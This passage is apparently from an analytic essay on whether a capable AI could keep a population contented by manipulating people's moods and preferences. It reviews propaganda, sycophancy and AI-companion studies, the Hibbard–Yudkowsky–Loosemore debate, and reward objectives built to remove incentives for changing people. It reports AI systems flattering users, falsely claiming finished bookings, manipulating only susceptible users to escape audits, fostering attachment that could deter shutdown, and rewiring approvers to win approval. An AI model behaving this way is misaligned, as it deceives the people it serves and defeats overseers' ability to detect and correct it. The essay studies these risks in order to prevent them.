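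Foreign news made students in Beijing less satisfied with their government, while foreign entertainment seems to have made East Germans more satisfied with theirs. A Controller that knew both results would allow foreign entertainment and block foreign news. But the German studies don't clearly show managed contentment, because enjoyable television slightly improves people's lives as well as distracting them from the rest of their lives.

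Many pleasures also wear off. People's moods tend to drift back towards their usual level after good or bad events, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. In the best-known study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman (1978) interviewed 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, barely above the 3.8 of people who lived nearby. The accident victims averaged 3.0, clearly lower than either group, although writers often cite the study as proof that people adapt to anything.

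Later studies that followed the same people for years suggest that adaptation is uneven. Richard Lucas and colleagues found in German data that marriage raised life satisfaction only for the first couple of years on average, whereas serious disability lowered it for much longer. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) studied Swedish lottery winners and found that big prizes still raised life satisfaction more than a decade later, though the effect on happiness was smaller. For a Controller comparing clinics with soothing messages, the messages may be cheaper per point at first, but a lasting improvement in people's circumstances might not need to be repeated every day.

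Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in a 2025 trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half in four weeks, much more than among people on a waiting list. That is a large effect on mood, but it comes from treating an illness in people who wanted help. It provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could keep a healthy person content in poor living conditions.

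### Electrodes

Bostrom's imagined AI puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres, and doctors have tried something like this. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on a 24-year-old man, known as B-19, whom he was trying to turn from gay to heterosexual. Heath implanted electrodes deep in the man's brain and gave him a button that activated them. In one three-hour session the man pressed the button about 1,500 times, and he protested when staff took it away.

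The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach doubt that B-19 felt limitless pleasure when he pressed the button. They distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again, and argue that different brain systems produce them. B-19 clearly wanted to press the button and felt aroused when he did, but Heath's reports contain little sign that he greatly enjoyed it.

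In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described another case, a woman who had an electrode implanted to relieve chronic pain. She came to stimulate herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back. She didn't want to want the stimulation, and a system trained on her button presses would never detect that meta-preference.

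Doctors have had mixed results treating depression with electrodes implanted in the brain. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted electrodes in 90 patients whom other treatments hadn't helped, and left them switched off in a third of the patients. After six months, 20% of patients with the current on had improved substantially, compared with 17% of those with it off. More improved over the next two years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation, so there was no comparison group. Nobody has shown that electrodes can keep a healthy person content for years, and using them on a whole country would require brain surgery on every citizen.

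### Changing wants

The split between wanting and liking also appears in people who use AI companions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user.

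At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. The warm versions also improved people's mood more after each conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month too.

Their attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and these ratings rose over the month for everyone, but faster with the warm AI. People who had talked to the warm AI were also keener to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. Yet after four weeks they scored no better than the cold AI's users on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being.

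About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, but 45% came to both want it and like it more. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest one put people off. The trial compared warm AI with cold AI, so it can't show exactly how either affects people compared with having no AI.

Whether this would help a Controller depends on how it is scored. A warm personality would help if the score measures how often people use its companion app, but four weeks of warmth would have gained it nothing if the score comes from a yearly satisfaction survey. The attachment might still be useful to it, because people who would be sad to lose their companion may hesitate to switch off the system that runs it.

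The trial also gives some support to the assumption in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation that using an AI can make people want more of what it offers. The effect was a much milder form of the craving in Parfit's drug example, and it took only a few minutes of use a day to produce.

A Controller that ran the schools would have much longer to influence people. China introduced new politics textbooks at different times in different provinces, and Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) compared university students who had used them with students who had just missed them. The students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and free markets less, as the government had intended.

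Such effects can last for decades. Using surveys from 1996 and 2006, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later. After reunification, East Germans wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did, and Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) estimated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear.

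Schooling is the slowest method and has the most durable effects in the evidence, but those effects are on political views and prejudices. Ruth's school had to make pupils enjoy a dull job for forty years, which neither the textbooks nor the Nazi schools had to do. Voigtländer and Voth also found that Nazi schooling worked best where anti-Semitism was already common, which fits Mercier's view. It might therefore be harder to teach children to dislike travel if most of them start out curious about other places.

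### How small effects add up

Because most of these effects are small and fade, it matters how quickly they fade compared with how often a Controller can repeat them. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a message each morning raises a person's life satisfaction by 0.01 points on the 0-to-10 scale, which is too little for anyone to notice. A fraction r of whatever has built up survives to the next day. Just after the message on day n, the total gain is

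0.01 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If r is less than 1, the total approaches a ceiling of 0.01 / (1 − r) however long the messages continue.

| Time for a gain to halve | After 30 days | After a year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 7 days | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 22 days | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 105 days | 0.27 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| Never | 0.30 | 3.65 | Top of the scale |

The same message is almost worthless if its effect halves every day, but very powerful if the effect lasts for months. The 22-day and 105-day rows roughly match the persuasion experiments. If about 39% of an effect remains after a month and it fades at a steady rate, it halves every 22 days. In the later follow-up, about 14% remained after some ten months, which implies halving about every 105 days. The two studies used different models and issues, which may explain the difference, but it may also be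 that most of a change in opinion fades within weeks and the rest lasts a long time.

Opinions may not be a good guide to moods, though. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, twenty conversations each lifted people's mood but together produced no measurable gain in emotional health, as one would expect if each lift faded within a day or so.

The table's figures also hold only if the hundredth message works as well as the first. If people get used to the messages, so that each one has 1% less effect than the one before, the total for gains that halve every 22 days peaks at about 0.19 points after less than two months and falls to 0.01 by the end of the year. To avoid this decline, a Controller would have to keep finding new things to say or use methods that people don't get used to.

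### How a Controller's situation would differ

Nobody has tested a superintelligence on a whole country, so drawing any conclusion about a Controller means extrapolating from this evidence in several ways. Some of these extrapolations make lasting contentment look more likely, and others make it look less likely.

The effects in the persuasion experiments probably faded partly because participants went back to friends, newspapers and political rivals who disagreed with the AI, though ordinary forgetting may explain some of the fading too. A Controller that chose the news could remove much of that opposition, so its influence might last longer. Consistent with this, Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) found in surveys from 116 countries that the arrival of mobile internet lowered people's approval of their governments only where the internet was uncensored. But none of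 the AI experiments kept rival sources away from people afterwards, so how long an AI's influence would last without them is a guess.

It is also unclear how repeated conversations would affect people over the long term. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the lasting effects of persuasion with people who had usually discussed an issue a few times at most, and they call for future work to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Kirk and colleagues tested repetition and found that it weakened enjoyment and strengthened attachment. A Controller would talk to people for decades, far beyond what either study tested.

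A superintelligence would also be more capable than the AIs in these experiments, but nobody knows how much that would help. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would move opinions only about 1.6 points further. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved opinions. So better methods may matter more than bigger models, and a superintelligence might find methods that nobody has thought of. But there might be hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, as in some theories of communication that the same researchers mention.

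People would also have to give the message their attention. The experiments used paid volunteers who had agreed to talk, and the researchers doubt that many people would hold long, demanding conversations about politics with an AI in their free time. This matters less for a Controller that runs schools and can put its message into lessons and entertainment. But Ruth's parents and grandparents went to different schools, and for the first few decades they could tell her what life used to be like.

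No experiment has combined all the methods. They might strengthen one another. Someone who enjoys her evenings with an AI companion may have less interest in foreign news, and without it she has less to be angry about. The methods might also weaken one another, since a person who discovers that a factory closure was left out of her news may stop trusting the companion too.

Finally, all these results are averages. The AI that beat champion debaters did not persuade 52% of the people who initially disagreed with its position. A Controller whose only goal was a higher average score could ignore such people and concentrate on those who were easier to please. If its goal was to keep nearly everyone content, it would have to find methods that worked on the others too.

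## Whether a capable AI would choose to manage people

An AI that could keep people content by managing their psychology might never do so. Some researchers think a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand that drugging or flattering people isn't what anyone means by making them happy, and would leave their minds alone. Others think it would understand this and still drug or flatter them. They have argued about this since at least 2003, when they were debating a proposal to build machines that love us.

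### Machines that love us

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines emotions instead of laws. Designers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build that knowledge into more intelligent machines as their basic values, with people's happiness serving as reward and their unhappiness as punishment. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and would treat those predictions as values too.

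Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that giving people euphoride, the drug that robots give to a bored wife in Williamson's *The Humanoids*, would meet such a machine's goal, as would making quintillions of microscopic mannequins with happy faces. He warned that the design would seem to work as long as the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose if it tried.

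Hibbard (2003) replied the next day under the heading *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (SIAI was Yudkowsky's institute). He thought Yudkowsky had described a reflex rather than intelligence, which he defined as using a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of one's actions. He argued that a machine with a good model would connect happiness with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, who loves its mother at first for warmth and milk and later for much more. Hibbard himself was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but he had never thought of giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

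This reply works against an AI that seeks the quickest way to make people smile, but less well against one that plans ahead. An AI with a good model of the world could predict that friends and freedom usually make people happy, but also which drugs or messages would do so with less effort. Ordinary addiction makes people miserable, so a far-sighted machine would avoid causing it, whereas euphoride leaves people cheerful. Hibbard cares about his wife, not just about how her voice sounds, so he would never drug her. He was sure that the values of any truly intelligent AI would grow richer, as a baby's do. But babies have human brains, and he didn't explain why a machine without one would develop as they do.

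The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also make it better than people at recognising human expressions, so it would certainly not mistake a molecule for a happy person. He added that he had moved on from the 2001 idea to a design in which the machine would keep learning what happiness is, guided by people's agreement.

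Yudkowsky (2006) replied that Hibbard was picturing an AI that looks over its code and hands it back if something seems wrong. But "the AI *is* the code", so it has no separate self that could object. Filling the galaxy with smiley faces seems stupid to us because it isn't what we wanted, but the AI would judge it by the values it had learned. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so its programmers can't teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the frowns of a few programmers would count for very little against so many smiles.

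In 2008 Yudkowsky expanded on the problem of recognition. If programmers train an AI on pictures of smiles labeled "yes" and pictures of frowns, cats and boats labeled "no", then "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all the labels. The two rules differ only on things that weren't in the pictures, so the AI can't tell from the pictures which rule its programmers meant. He also argued that perfect recognition wouldn't help, because an AI that knew exactly what people count as a human smile could wire everyone's face into a permanent one. Under Hibbard's newer design, an AI that needed people's agreement could manufacture it.

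The mannequins and the drug raise different problems. An AI that counts mannequins as happy people has made a recognition error, and on this point later progress has supported Hibbard, because today's AI models easily tell a smiley face from a happy person. Researchers can still design images that fool these models, though, and an AI that searched for whatever scored highest might find such images too. Euphoride produces real smiles on real people, so there is no recognition error to correct. Better recognition therefore does little to prevent managed contentment, because there too real people really feel better.

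### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took Hibbard's side. He considered a superintelligence that is told to maximise human happiness and rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so he found it odd to call a machine that proposed it superintelligent. He thought it incoherent to imagine an AI that was clever enough to be unstoppable yet believed kindness might mean forcing people into something they violently opposed.

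Loosemore blamed what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that the AIs in these stories treat their own conclusions as beyond question. He argued that a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts are vague, its knowledge goes out of date and it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short. If its programmers said that the plan for the jars came from a design error, it ought to take them seriously. The story makes sense only if the AI doesn't care about the error.

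Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, had replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2013. Like Bostrom, he thought that an AI could know what its programmers meant and still not care. It could admit to every weakness on Loosemore's list and believe everything its programmers told it without changing its plans. Similarly, a salesman can know which insurance a customer needs and sell him a different policy because the commission is higher. Loosemore's list gives the AI reasons to doubt its beliefs, but Bensinger's answer is that it can doubt them without giving up its goals.

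Loosemore also suggested adding code that would check the AI's plans against what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this in 2011 and feared that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction would rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to check its plans before acting would rewire anyone without checking first.

Whether a capable AI would choose to manage people depends on how its designers write the rule about approval. If approval is a score, the AI can raise it by rewiring the programmers' brains. Rewiring them without asking would break the rule if the AI instead needs their permission before it does anything. A permission rule would probably prevent such rewiring, but it would do less about milder influence, because the AI has to describe a plan to ask about it, and the description affects the answer.

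Loosemore expected human-level AI to come from a design he called swarm relaxation, in which behavior results from a great many weak constraints acting against one another rather than from a single goal statement. He pointed out that about seven billion people already had minds of this kind, while nobody had built a human-level AI of the rigidly logical kind. He thought that a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction in itself and rebuild itself as the safer kind. This seems too hopeful, since an AI that did not want to do what people meant would see nothing to repair. The human example is also less reassuring than he suggests, since people with ordinary minds have run propaganda ministries.

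### What language models add

Today's chatbots can hold a sensible conversation about happiness, which no machine could do when Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Loosemore wrote. If you ask one to help make your mother happy on her birthday, it will suggest taking her to lunch rather than giving her morphine, though no programmer defined happiness for it. This is evidence for Hibbard and Loosemore, because it shows that a system can learn what people mean from their writing and that training can get it to act accordingly. Language models are also closer to Loosemore's swarm than to the logical machines he criticised, because no line of their code states a goal.

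Yet evidence from the same models also supports Bensinger's view. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They used another version of Claude to find the conversations in which Claude fed people's delusions or made their moral judgements for them. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale of severity, so one Claude model could reliably spot bad validation in replies that Claude models had written. This suggests that being able to recognise pandering doesn't stop a model from doing it, although the comparison is imperfect because the researchers had told the judging model exactly what to look for.

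The birthday lunch is also a weak test, because lunch pleases your mother, you and whoever rates the chatbot's answer. Bensinger and Loosemore disagree about what an AI does when the answer that earns the reward isn't what the person meant.

### An AI with no use for people

Yudkowsky doesn't expect a superintelligence to keep people content. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that an AI is very unlikely to end up caring about people in the right way. Training shapes an AI's behaviour without giving anyone precise control over what it ends up wanting, so they expect its desires to be strange and complicated. Keeping people flourishing wouldn't be the most efficient way to satisfy most such desires. They think even keeping happy humans in a "terrarium" is a narrow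 and unlikely outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that cares about us slightly, and some of their examples come close to managed contentment. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might let humanity grow and change, but influence the changes so that people gradually became what it preferred. *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement, discusses whether an AI might preserve us as we preserve nature. They answer that we don't want to preserve all of nature as it is. Given the technology, many people would alter the flies whose larvae eat living animals so that the victims at least felt no pain. An AI might find some human states of mind just as abhorrent, and breed people who never feel lonely or who have no music.

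On this view, an AI would manage people's contentment only if its developers had almost succeeded in giving it the values they intended. It would have to care about human beings in particular, and about how they feel, but not about whether their beliefs are true or their wants are their own. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers who could get that close could probably get the rest right too. They make a similar point about an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty.

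Their argument is about what an AI would do once it could reshape the world, and much of it rests on analogy. If they are right, a population of soothed citizens is unlikely to be the final outcome, though it could still occur earlier. Developers already train chatbots partly on whether users like the answers, and those chatbots have to deal with people as they are. Researchers can measure what such training does to a model.

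### Training on approval

Some early evidence came from a 2022 simulation in which Micah Carroll and three co-authors used reinforcement learning to train a recommender system to keep simulated users engaged over a long period. The system learned to shift the users' preferences. When the researchers penalised it for moving those preferences too far from where a safer system would have left them, it shifted them less and still kept the users engaged. The researchers had written the rules for how the users' preferences changed, so the experiment showed that a system can discover this strategy when it increases engagement, but not whether it would do so with real people.

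In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained a small language model as a chatbot, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. The chatbot learned to game the ratings, for instance by telling users it had made a booking when it had failed to. In the most worrying experiment, manipulation worked on only about 2% of users. The chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with nearly everyone else, so a developer who read a random sample of its conversations might have found nothing wrong. Adding safety training sometimes helped, but sometimes it just made the manipulation subtler.

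A milder version of this reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people and endorsed almost anything they said, so the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

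In two published explanations, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual automatic tests looked fine and users in a trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said it should have listened to the testers. Its pre-launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

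This is an example of Goodhart's law in a real product, with thumbs-up ratings as the measure. But The Decoder also reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained in sycophancy after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. In that case, people decided to manage users' feelings, and the model carried out their decision.

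### How common flattery is, and what it does

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case, but ordinary models flatter too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models on thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had judged that they were. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these.

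One person asked whether they were wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that you take your rubbish home if there are no bins. GPT-4o told the person they weren't in the wrong and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects in the imagined disputes were roughly two to three times as large. It made no difference whether the AI sounded warm or mechanical, or whether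 participants thought a person had written the reply.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described the AI as "objective" or "fair". Training a model on such ratings would teach it to take people's side.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of the same thing outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025. Severe cases, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made things up, were rare, at 0.076% of conversations, but that rate would still mean about 76,000 cases a day for a chatbot with a hundred million daily conversations. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the share with at least a moderate risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions rose to about 8%. When Claude did distort someone's view of reality, it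 mostly did so by agreeing with them rather than by inventing things. In some conversations, it answered a user's theory about secret persecution with the word "CONFIRMED".

Users often started this themselves by asking for reassurance, then built on whatever they got. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a reward model trained on examples to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

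Some users later regretted acting on Claude's advice. A few who had sent messages Claude had written for them came back to say things like "it wasn't me". A rating given at the end of a conversation can't reflect regret that comes the following week. The researchers allow for another explanation, that many people simply like to hand over decisions.

### When AI advice pulled people back

An experiment from March 2026 seems to point the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists often study. The decisions included how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how to invest money and how to update an estimate after new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to an AI for about three minutes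 before deciding.

The AI was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that people would hold more extreme views afterward.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The average choice of people who had leaned towards a higher number came down by 0.113 standard deviations, and the average choice of those who had leaned towards a lower one went up by 0.103. The gap between them shrank by 0.216, about a fifth of its size among people who hadn't talked to an AI. It shrank by similar amounts in moral and non-moral decisions. On questions with a correct answer, people who talked to the AI also made smaller errors.

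The flattery still had an effect. Some participants talked to a version that the researchers had told to help them feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. With that version, the gap was almost the same as with no AI. This is probably because the ordinary AI mentioned enough things people had overlooked to outweigh its habit of agreeing with them, and the more sycophantic one didn't.

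People also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less likely to choose it again, though this last result was weak. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the study's ordinary version, and newer models weren't clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

### How both results could be true

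Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took people's side with one that told them they were wrong. They didn't include a neutral AI for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared talking to an AI with not talking to one.

Suppose a man thinks he was 60% in the right in a quarrel with his sister. A critical AI might bring him down to 40%, and a mildly flattering one to 55%. The flattering AI would leave him 15 points surer of himself than the critical one, but 5 points less sure than if he had talked to neither. These figures are invented, but both studies' findings could describe people like him, and in both, more flattery leaves people closer to their original view.

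The topic may matter as well. An AI can contribute facts when it helps someone invest, but when a man describes a quarrel with his sister, it has only his side of the story, and he would like to be told he behaved well. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks were moral, but sharing $3 with a stranger doesn't put people's self-image at stake the way a family row does. The researchers also paid participants for accuracy on many tasks, which gave them a reason to listen. If the topic is what matters, flattery would do the most harm in the same personal conversations where Sharma and colleagues found most of the risk.

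The findings about what people like are easier to reconcile. Participants in one study preferred agreement to criticism, and those in the other preferred the usual amount of agreement to more of it. So approval may rise with flattery up to a point and then fall. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near that point. Kirk and colleagues' companion trial also fits this pattern, since the warmest version put people off. If so, an AI trained to please people would settle on a moderate, believable amount of flattery, which is also harder to notice than gushing.

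*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) examines repeated use of a flattering AI, which the evidence above does not cover. In its three-week trial, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. People normally prefer advice from those close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among users of the sycophantic AI than among users of the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It seemed to come from users feeling understood rather than becoming more certain of their views.

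That effect is modest, but it matters for a Controller. Friends and relatives are the people most likely to tell Maria that her app is flattering her. If she asks them for advice less often, she is less likely to hear it.

### A habit or a plan

Choosing to manage people involves predicting how their minds will change and acting in order to change them. A model can flatter people without such a plan, because training can make it flatter much as tips make a waiter cheerful, even if it has no idea what the flattery will do to anyone.

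The difference should show up in behaviour. A planner would sometimes give up approval now to get more later, like the AI that loses 100 points by showing Bob his first conspiracy content. If someone blocked one method, it would look for another. The studies of Claude and of the 11 leading models didn't test for either behaviour, and their findings can be explained without a plan. Training on ratings of single replies is also unlikely to produce long-term schemes, because a thumbs-up for one reply doesn't reward a model for its effect on what the user will want next year.

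The two simulations come closer to showing an AI choosing to manage people. Carroll's recommender was rewarded for later engagement, and it learned to change what people wanted. Williams's chatbot picked out the people on whom manipulation worked. But a learned rule such as "if the user seems easily led, say what pleases them" could fully explain the chatbot's behavior, and the people in both experiments were simulated.

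There is good evidence that training on approval teaches models to please people at the expense of their judgement, and that users often reward them for it. But there is no comparable evidence that a deployed chatbot has tried to change what its users believe or want so that they will be easier to satisfy. A habit of pleasing people is also easier to correct than a plan to manage them. OpenAI withdrew its update within days and the model did nothing to stop it, whereas an AI with such a plan might expect the correction and try to prevent it.

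But the Controller could still manage people a good deal out of habit. A system that runs the news and the schools, and has learned to say what people like to hear, would soothe them every day without intending to. It probably wouldn't accept twenty years of lower scores to raise children who love warehouse work, because that would take a reward that depends on outcomes decades later.

Cheng and colleagues urge developers to look beyond immediate satisfaction to long-term outcomes. A model penalized for users' later regrets would be rewarded less for flattering them now. But training for long-term outcomes can also reward slower kinds of influence if developers still measure success by how satisfied people say they are. The same problem can arise with recommender systems that plan further ahead to avoid clickbait.

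## What an AI could serve other than present satisfaction

A developer who stops training an AI on people's immediate ratings still needs another way to score it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The first, the real-time objective, scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step.

One of their examples shows what is wrong with that objective. An AI can leave a person alone or, much as a soothing message would, put them in a different state of mind. We can read this state as a good mood that adds 20 points to every rating. In their ordinary mood, the person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the good mood, the ratings are 25 and 20, so they prefer being left alone by five points in both moods. But over ten steps, the ratings total 50 if the AI always leaves them alone and 185 if it influences them at every step except the last. A hedonist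 might prefer the higher total, but Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect a judgement that every version of the person shares.

Several alternatives keep the real-time formula, R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), but replace θₜ, the person's present state of mind, with someone else's.

### The last word or the first

The final-reward objective rates every step as the person would at the end of the run (θ_H). People often judge better in hindsight. For example, a pupil may resent a strict teacher at fifteen and be grateful at thirty.

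But the AI can change the person who gives the final rating. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist took three steps to become worthwhile under the real-time objective, but it is worthwhile immediately under the final objective. If the AI shows him conspiracy content once, he changes and rates that choice at +100, whereas if left alone he would have rated that at +10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery in it has already influenced them.

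The initial-reward objective judges outcomes by θ₀, the person's preferences at the start. Later changes in Bob's preferences don't count, so the AI would seem to have no reason to cause them. This protects Bob if the developer records his preferences before he has seen any conspiracy content.

Suppose the developer records Bob's preferences a month after his cousin has converted him. The AI now earns 100 points whenever it shows him the content and loses 100 whenever it doesn't. At the fifth step, an old friend talks Bob out of his beliefs, and he would now rate the content at −100. The AI still counts it as +100, so it shows him more, and by the sixth step he is a conspiracy theorist again. Over ten steps it scores 1,000, the same as if the friend had never talked to him. This is an example of lock-in affecting one person. The developer could ask Bob for his preferences again every few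 months, but unless she asked between his friend's visit and his return to the conspiracy theories, he would tell her to carry on.

The same thing can happen to harmless tastes. In the *Overcooked* scenario, a robot that served the player's initial love of plates would instead keep them away from the onions. If the player was about to drop an onion in a pot, which would help finish the soup, the robot would gain by blocking them, because delivering a single onion would move the player's taste halfway towards onions.

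Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what a milder version might do to a society in which everyone has a personal AI. Each assistant keeps a running record of its user's values and pulls the user towards that record. Meanwhile circumstances change, and people do better if their values keep up. When circumstances drift steadily, a user's values trail behind them by

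(α + λ) / (λ × w)

steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record and w is how fast people learn from experience. With the default settings (λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), people trail by 20 steps if the assistant exerts no pull, by 40 steps at the default pull of 0.1, and by 120 steps if the pull is five times stronger. Updating the record five times faster cuts the 40 steps to 24, so an assistant does much less harm if it notices when its user has changed.

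This mathematical model uses no data from real users and assumes that adapting to circumstances is good for people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral duty. When a Controller creates the circumstances, an assistant that slowed people's adaptation might protect them. Ruth, whose school taught her to love warehouse routine, might have been better off if something had helped her keep the tastes she had at five.

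### The reluctant poet

Serving someone's initial wishes can also turn them into a person who hates the result. Take Parfit's would-be poet, whom Carroll and colleagues call Derek and who would rate a poet's life at −10 per step once he was living it. Suppose that today's ambitious Derek would rate each step of a poet's life at +10 and each step of his present life at 0. (Only the −10 comes from the paper.)

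Over ten steps, the initial objective gives 100 points for making him a poet and nothing for leaving him alone, so the AI encourages him. After the first step he has changed and can't stand the work. He rates each of the other nine steps at −10, so the ratings he gives as he lives through all ten total −80. The AI still records 100. It can see that he is miserable, but it scores every step by the preferences he had at the start.

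Some readers may side with the AI here. Many people choose a hard life to achieve something they want, and we don't always think they chose badly. But the AI would keep Derek writing no matter how much he came to hate it, and few people would want an assistant like that.

Under the final objective, the best policy is to make Derek a poet at every step except the last and then stop, so that he recovers his ambition in time to approve of the whole sequence. But an AI that recalculated its plan at each step would keep putting off stopping.

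To avoid lock-in, a developer might let the preferences that count change as they would have changed without the AI. The natural-shifts objective does this. At each step it averages the ratings of every version of the person, weighted by how likely that version would have been if the AI had done nothing:

Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no AI influence) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ).

If a child would have grown out of wanting sweets for dinner, the AI stops serving them. But this doesn't help Derek. Without the AI, he would have stayed an ambitious man who never writes, so the AI serves that man's preferences and again produces an unhappy poet. The AI also gets no credit under this objective for helping people change for the better. If a man would have drifted into alcoholism without the AI, it would come to serve the preferences he would have had as an alcoholic.

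### Removing the reward for changing people

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt used causal reasoning to reach a similar idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). A Controller's school can make its pupils more satisfied by teaching them skills that get them jobs they would have liked anyway, or by teaching them to like whatever jobs there are. Farquhar and colleagues would diagram both routes from the school to the score and mark people's preferences as a "delicate" part of the world. Training would then reward the AI only for effects that don't pass through them.

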